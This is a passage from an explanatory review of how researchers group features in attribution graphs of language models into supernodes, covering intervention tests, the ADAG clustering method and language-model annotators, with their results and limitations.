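| Capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 31.4% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
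| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 23.5% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

Each random set had as many features as the labeled groups, spread over the same layers. The figures are for the best of three random sets after a search over strengths. The last column gives results for enough top-ranked features to match the groups' total influence in the graph. Neither control had the seven variants, so the best-variant column again has an advantage.

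The default setting, which used all three groups at a factor of 20, worked for only 6.7% of the book swaps. Most of the improvement over this default on book swaps came from leaving out a group. In a separate comparison of the variants, amplifying and suppressing the book and author groups worked 66.7% of the time, but adding the character group cut this to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo think the character features represent what the model reads rather than what it should produce.

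The results for capitals and books are still well above both controls. The appendix lists a 4.6% success rate for single random sets on capitals, which is inconsistent with the best-of-three rate of 0.7%. Both figures are far below the groups' 31.4% at default settings. The painting results are much weaker evidence. The influence-matched control covered only 56 of the swaps, and its difference from the groups was not statistically significant. The scoring was also lenient. One painting swap counted as a success even though "Claude" barely reached a probability of 6% and the original answer, "Georges", still dominated.

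The random sets suppressed the original answer surprisingly often. For capitals, the rate was 83.4%, compared with 92.8% for the labeled groups, and in the other three domains it was higher than the labeled groups' rate. So if inhibiting a large group removes an answer, that is weak evidence that the group has the right label. Swaps give stronger evidence, as do selective effects like those in the Dallas experiment on Haiku.

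### What a successful test establishes

A successful swap shows that the features jointly affect the answer. In one test with Facebook as the target, amplifying the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential features never produced the right founder at any strength tried, but amplifying all 67 features in the set sometimes did.

Constrained patching adds up the changes from all the features in a supernode, so an effect doesn't show that every member contributes. A few strong members can produce the effect even if several others are irrelevant. Members with opposite effects can also partly cancel out, which is why *ADAG* tries to keep them in separate groups. Measuring each member's effect would require changing features individually or leaving them out one at a time.

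A successful intervention also doesn't show that a grouping is the only good one. If a researcher splits "Texas" into two groups and inhibits both by the same factor, the model receives the same change as before. Very different selections can also work. In the Dallas comparison, one selection had about 4 amplified features and the other had 96.5. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses a third method, in which a language model groups features by reading their descriptions. These groups also passed a constrained patching test on two-step capital questions. Setting the group for the intermediate state or country to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised that probability.

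Failed interventions can be more informative about a supernode's label than successful ones. Birardi and Paulo tried to change the model's answer from the founder of the company behind Windows to the founder of Oculus by amplifying the "company" group for Oculus. The model's probability for "Rift", the name of an Oculus headset, rose to about 55%, while the probability for the founder's first name, "Palmer", stayed near zero. The features had a strong and specific effect, but the group seems to have represented the product rather than the company.

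## How subjective is the grouping, and can it be automated?

Even when an intervention supports a supernode diagram, another researcher might have drawn a different one. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic call grouping "inherently somewhat subjective" but find it important for making key mechanisms clear. Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, describe their diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

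### The costs of grouping by hand

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* estimates that manual grouping takes one to two researcher-hours per graph, and Birardi and Paulo give about two hours for someone experienced. People had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025, according to *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint post by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations. Annotating all of those by hand would take roughly four to eight years of full-time work.

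Ameisen and colleagues also think that grouping probably loses information, and that it makes mechanisms harder to compare across prompts. No single feature was active on all twelve of their "during" prompts, so the "say during" supernodes for two of those prompts might share no features. A researcher who treated the two supernodes as the same step would be relying on their labels, which are also a matter of judgement.

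Labels can be plausible but wrong. The researchers made numerous errors when labeling addition features, such as mistaking the "6 + 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature. They also struggled to tell apart features that track the rough size of a number at different scales. Sometimes they couldn't tell whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or those inputs were just common in the dataset.

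An error like the "6 + 9" one could easily go unnoticed in an intervention. The mislabeled feature would have gone into the "sum ends in 5" group, and the diagram would have lost the lookup step. But both kinds of feature push the answer towards a final 5, so suppressing the merged group would presumably still have disrupted the last digit, as expected.

Ameisen and colleagues expect more problems outside arithmetic, where they suspect that labels such as "unknown entity" and "harmful request" lump together features with specialised roles at different depths of the model.

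The published diagrams are also a favourable sample, because Lindsey and colleagues drew their case studies from the quarter or so of attempted prompts that gave them satisfying insight. With no measure of how coherent the groups are or how much the simplified diagrams leave out, readers mostly have to judge both for themselves.

### Does the right grouping depend on the question?

The main argument for grouping features by hand is that the right groups depend on the claim a researcher wants to make. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate grouping by clustering features by their decoder vectors (the directions in which features write to the model) and by the graph's table of edge weights. They found that no automated method could produce the range of groupings they needed, but they don't give figures for these attempts.

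This defence explains why someone studying how a model adds would separate features that someone studying the final digit of its answer could merge, but not why two people with the same question might group features differently. To measure how much they disagree, several researchers would have to group the same graph independently and compare which pairs of features they put together. No published study seems to have done this.

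Different teams have grouped graphs for the Dallas question by hand, which is the closest thing to such evidence. The groups for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B all include some version of "Texas", "capital" and "say a capital". Only the Llama version has "location" and "say a location", and only the Gemma version has a group for prepositions followed by place names. The agreement is encouraging, but the later annotators presumably knew the Haiku diagram. The differences are also hard to interpret because the models and their units differ.

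Grouping features can hide whether they reflect one mechanism or several. In the *Landscape* post, Lindsey and colleagues discuss how models find a rhyme for "bent", apparently using features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with features for the full "-ent" rhyme. The model may combine several rough heuristics, or the transcoder may have split one mechanism into pieces. A supernode called "rhymes with bent" would look the same in both cases. The post lists making supernode grouping "more systematic or even automated" as an open question.

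### ADAG: grouping by causes and effects

*ADAG*, released in April 2026, objects to the evidence that people use. Text examples show where a feature is active, and promoted tokens show its direct effect on the next word. This evidence can miss a feature's dependence on much earlier text or its effect on the output at a much later position. The researchers call this "locality bias".

In a test of 128 random MLP neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the preceding eight tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Neurons could also have distant effects. More than half the time, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to a predicted token was at an earlier position than the one where the model predicted it.

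The objection is fair for groupings based only on text examples and promoted tokens. It is less fair for those of Ameisen and colleagues, who sometimes grouped features by their edges in the graph, which can connect distant tokens. The experiment also used neurons, and transcoder features may be more or less local than neurons.

ADAG replaces this evidence with an attribution profile, which has two parts. For a feature with activation $a$, input token embeddings $x_i$ and scores $z_j$ for the possible next tokens, the profile contains

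$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j = a\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial a}$$

The first list estimates how much of the feature's activation comes from each input token. The second estimates how much the feature adds to or subtracts from each possible output.

To compare two features on a prompt, the program calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists and of their output lists. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the results, $u$ and $v$:

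$$s = \frac{2uv}{u+v}$$

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. With an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If the features have opposite effects on the outputs, $v$ becomes zero and so does $s$. This is meant to avoid grouping features that promote an answer with features that suppress it.

The program then averages $s$ over all prompts where both features appear in the circuit. This produces a network in which similar features have strong links. Spectral clustering uses the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from this network to place strongly linked features close together, then divides them into a chosen number of groups.

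Using many prompts should make mechanisms easier to compare, since the same group can appear in more than one graph. But ADAG sets the similarity between two features to zero if they never appear on the same prompt. Two such narrow "say during" features would therefore be grouped only if other features connected them, even if they had the same function.

A similar problem arises with steps in a chain, because ADAG's profiles cover the two ends of a path but not the middle. On 36 + 59, the "6 + 9" and "sum ends in 5" features both trace back to the same digits and promote the same answers. On 37 + 58, only the "sum ends in 5" features should be active, but ADAG ignores that prompt when it measures the similarity of the two kinds because the "6 + 9" features are inactive. ADAG may therefore merge the two steps that Ameisen and colleagues wanted to separate.

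### How well ADAG's groups hold together

The researchers tested their method on questions about state capitals, again using neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table compares it with three alternatives. Each cell gives the result for 16 groups, then for 64.

| Method | Variation in group size | Silhouette score | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
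| Ordinary mean, negatives set to zero | 0.25 / 0.40 | −0.10 / 0.14 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
| The same, without normalising the network | 1.79 / 2.04 | 0.09 / 0.27 | 0.5% / 5.2% |
| k-means on the raw profiles | 2.97 / 4.16 | −0.06 / 0.02 | 14.4% / 10.3% |

Variation is the standard deviation of group sizes divided by their mean, so it is low when the groups are similar in size. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when features resemble their own group much more than the nearest other group. Opposing pairs are pairs of features in the same group whose effects have opposite signs on every output considered.

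ADAG does very well at avoiding opposing pairs, which the harmonic mean was designed to prevent. All the methods have low silhouette scores, and even the best score in the table, 0.27, comes with very uneven groups. This suggests that the neurons don't form clearly separated groups, at least as measured by these profiles. If so, a person would also have to draw many of the boundaries somewhat arbitrarily.

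The full analysis used 64 groups. The model originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the group labeled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing a group for the first tokens of capital cities made "Texas" the top answer. Most groups had little effect when removed alone.

These results fit the two-step account, but the label "Dallas Texas" is a little awkward for it. The diagram for Haiku separates the city from the state to show a step from one to the other. If this group contains neurons for both, it is useful for steering but less useful for showing that step.

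ADAG also writes its own labels. For eight hand-made groups on the Dallas prompt, a language model's descriptions were about as good as an expert's at predicting which input tokens mattered (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and better at predicting effects on the output (0.81 and 0.65). The model's score was for the best of 20 descriptions, which must have helped. This comparison tests how well people and models label groups that someone has already chosen.

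### Asking a language model to group the features

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* takes a simpler approach, using GPT-5 mini:

1. The model describes each feature from five text examples and the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses.
2. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and sorts them into named groups, leaving out irrelevant ones.
3. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, rarely creating a new group.
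4. It reviews the result, merging equivalent groups, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features.

The researchers compared the results with 15 hand-annotated graphs for Gemma-2-2B. They had a language model summarise each group, then gave another model two tests. In feature detection, it had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a group member. In text detection, it had to pick which five of ten text samples activate a group member.

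| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Language model, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Language model, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Chance | 10% | 50% | – |

The top-50 setting is the fairer comparison because its groups are about the same size as the human ones. The language model scores 14 points higher on feature detection, but this test is biased in its favour because the model sorted the features by reading descriptions, and the test measures whether the descriptions in a group match. Text detection is more independent because it uses text that activates the features, and there the two are nearly tied.

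Even random groups beat chance on feature detection, presumably because a group's summary draws on the description of the feature that the test model has to find. The 93.4% for all features is also hard to interpret, because the wrong options come from features left out of the groups. Once the annotator has sorted the whole graph, these should mostly be irrelevant or grammatical features, which are easy to rule out.

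More importantly, both tests favour groups whose members are about the same thing. The "Michael Jordan" supernode includes features for other celebrities and a "synergy" feature, so it would probably do badly, although Ameisen and colleagues had a reason for including each feature. The annotator doesn't see a feature's layer, token position or edges, so it can't check whether members promote each other or affect later features in the same way, and the tests don't check this either. The tests show that a language model can make groups as easy to recognise as a person's, but not that those groups explain the computation equally well.

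The test on two-step capital questions is closer to that goal. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country on 97 of 100 prompts. It missed relevant features on two of the other three, and the pruned graph for the third contained none. Its groups also passed an intervention test. This is a strong result, but the researchers knew which group to look for, and a state or country is easy to recognise from text examples.

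Arithmetic was harder because the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of the computation. This is roughly what one would expect, since people often mislabeled addition features from text examples.

Low cost makes new kinds of search possible. The researchers annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were, and reviewed the top ten themselves, of which they considered two worth presenting. At 5 cents each, annotating the graphs would cost about $50, while finding such candidates by hand would have taken 1,000 hours or more. In one of the two, Gemma-2-2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that it was planning ahead, but it may just associate "North Fork"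 with rivers.

### Where judgement remains

Automation moves many of the decisions from individual graphs to the design of the method. In ADAG, a researcher chooses the number of groups, the prompts to analyse together and the minimum contribution a neuron needs to enter the circuit. More groups might separate Dallas from Texas, but might also split a group the researcher would rather keep whole. The silhouette score can help in choosing the number of groups, but it can't determine which distinctions matter for a particular claim.

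Probe prompting relies on fixed thresholds. Birardi and Paulo adjusted these on a few pilot circuits and didn't measure how much the groups would change if the thresholds moved by 10% or 20%. For example, they restricted the Say-X role to features in layer 7 or later because of a rough pattern they saw in Gemma-2-2B, so the cutoff might not suit another model. The program also applies its rules in a fixed order and assigns each feature the role of the first rule it matches.

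With the language-model annotator, most of the judgement is in the instructions. They tell the model to leave out nearly all grammatical features, keep group names to five words, and exclude groups that seem unrelated to the rest of the diagram. Some of the guidance suits questions about capitals particularly well, such as the advice to prefer "say California" to "say a place" and to lean towards keeping neighbouring states. Other guidance might remove something a person would keep. For instance, the annotator would probably rename or remove the preposition group in the public Dallas graph.

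Written rules have an advantage over a researcher's unstated preferences because anyone can read them, change one and rerun the program to see which groups remain. But a bad rule affects every graph. A program that sorts features only by topic will miss the lookup step in one addition problem after another, while a person who overlooks it once may notice it in the next problem.
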